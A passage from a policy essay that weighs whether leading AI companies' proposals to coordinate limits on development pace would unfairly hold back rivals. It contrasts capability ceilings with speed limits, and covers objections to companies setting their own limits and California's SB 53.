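Critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow their rivals. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which may worry a smaller competitor.

Whether leaders gain depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leader has a capability score of 100 and a rival has 90, and each would normally gain 10 points a year. A ceiling of 100 stops the leader at once and lets the rival catch up after a year. A rule that halves everyone's speed keeps the gap at 10 points, and the rival needs two years to reach 100 instead of one. So the objection is stronger against limits on speed than against ceilings. A rule could also exempt developers well behind the frontier, as long as they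 did not help a leader avoid its own limit.

The leaders have also accepted some disadvantages that their rivals did not share. Anthropic delayed a model, and OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September and that this hurt its competitive position. Pachocki's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. Both companies also had security problems to fix, so these actions do not prove that their motives are pure, but a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have had little reason to go first.

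A more basic objection is that companies should not set the limits on their own conduct. Even if every developer joined and kept its word, they could agree on the pace that was best for them and ignore the danger to everyone else, as developers do in the race model. Altman and Brockman accept part of this objection, saying that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But a limit the companies had already chosen would probably become the starting point for that decision. The companies also hold most of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see what METR had to leave out.

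Those who favour acting now reply that legislation takes time and that companies can learn which limits work before lawmakers have to choose them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and said he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. California's SB 53 gives this reply some support. Several companies had voluntarily written safety frameworks before the law made it a legal duty to publish and follow one. The state still left each company to decide how much to promise in its framework.
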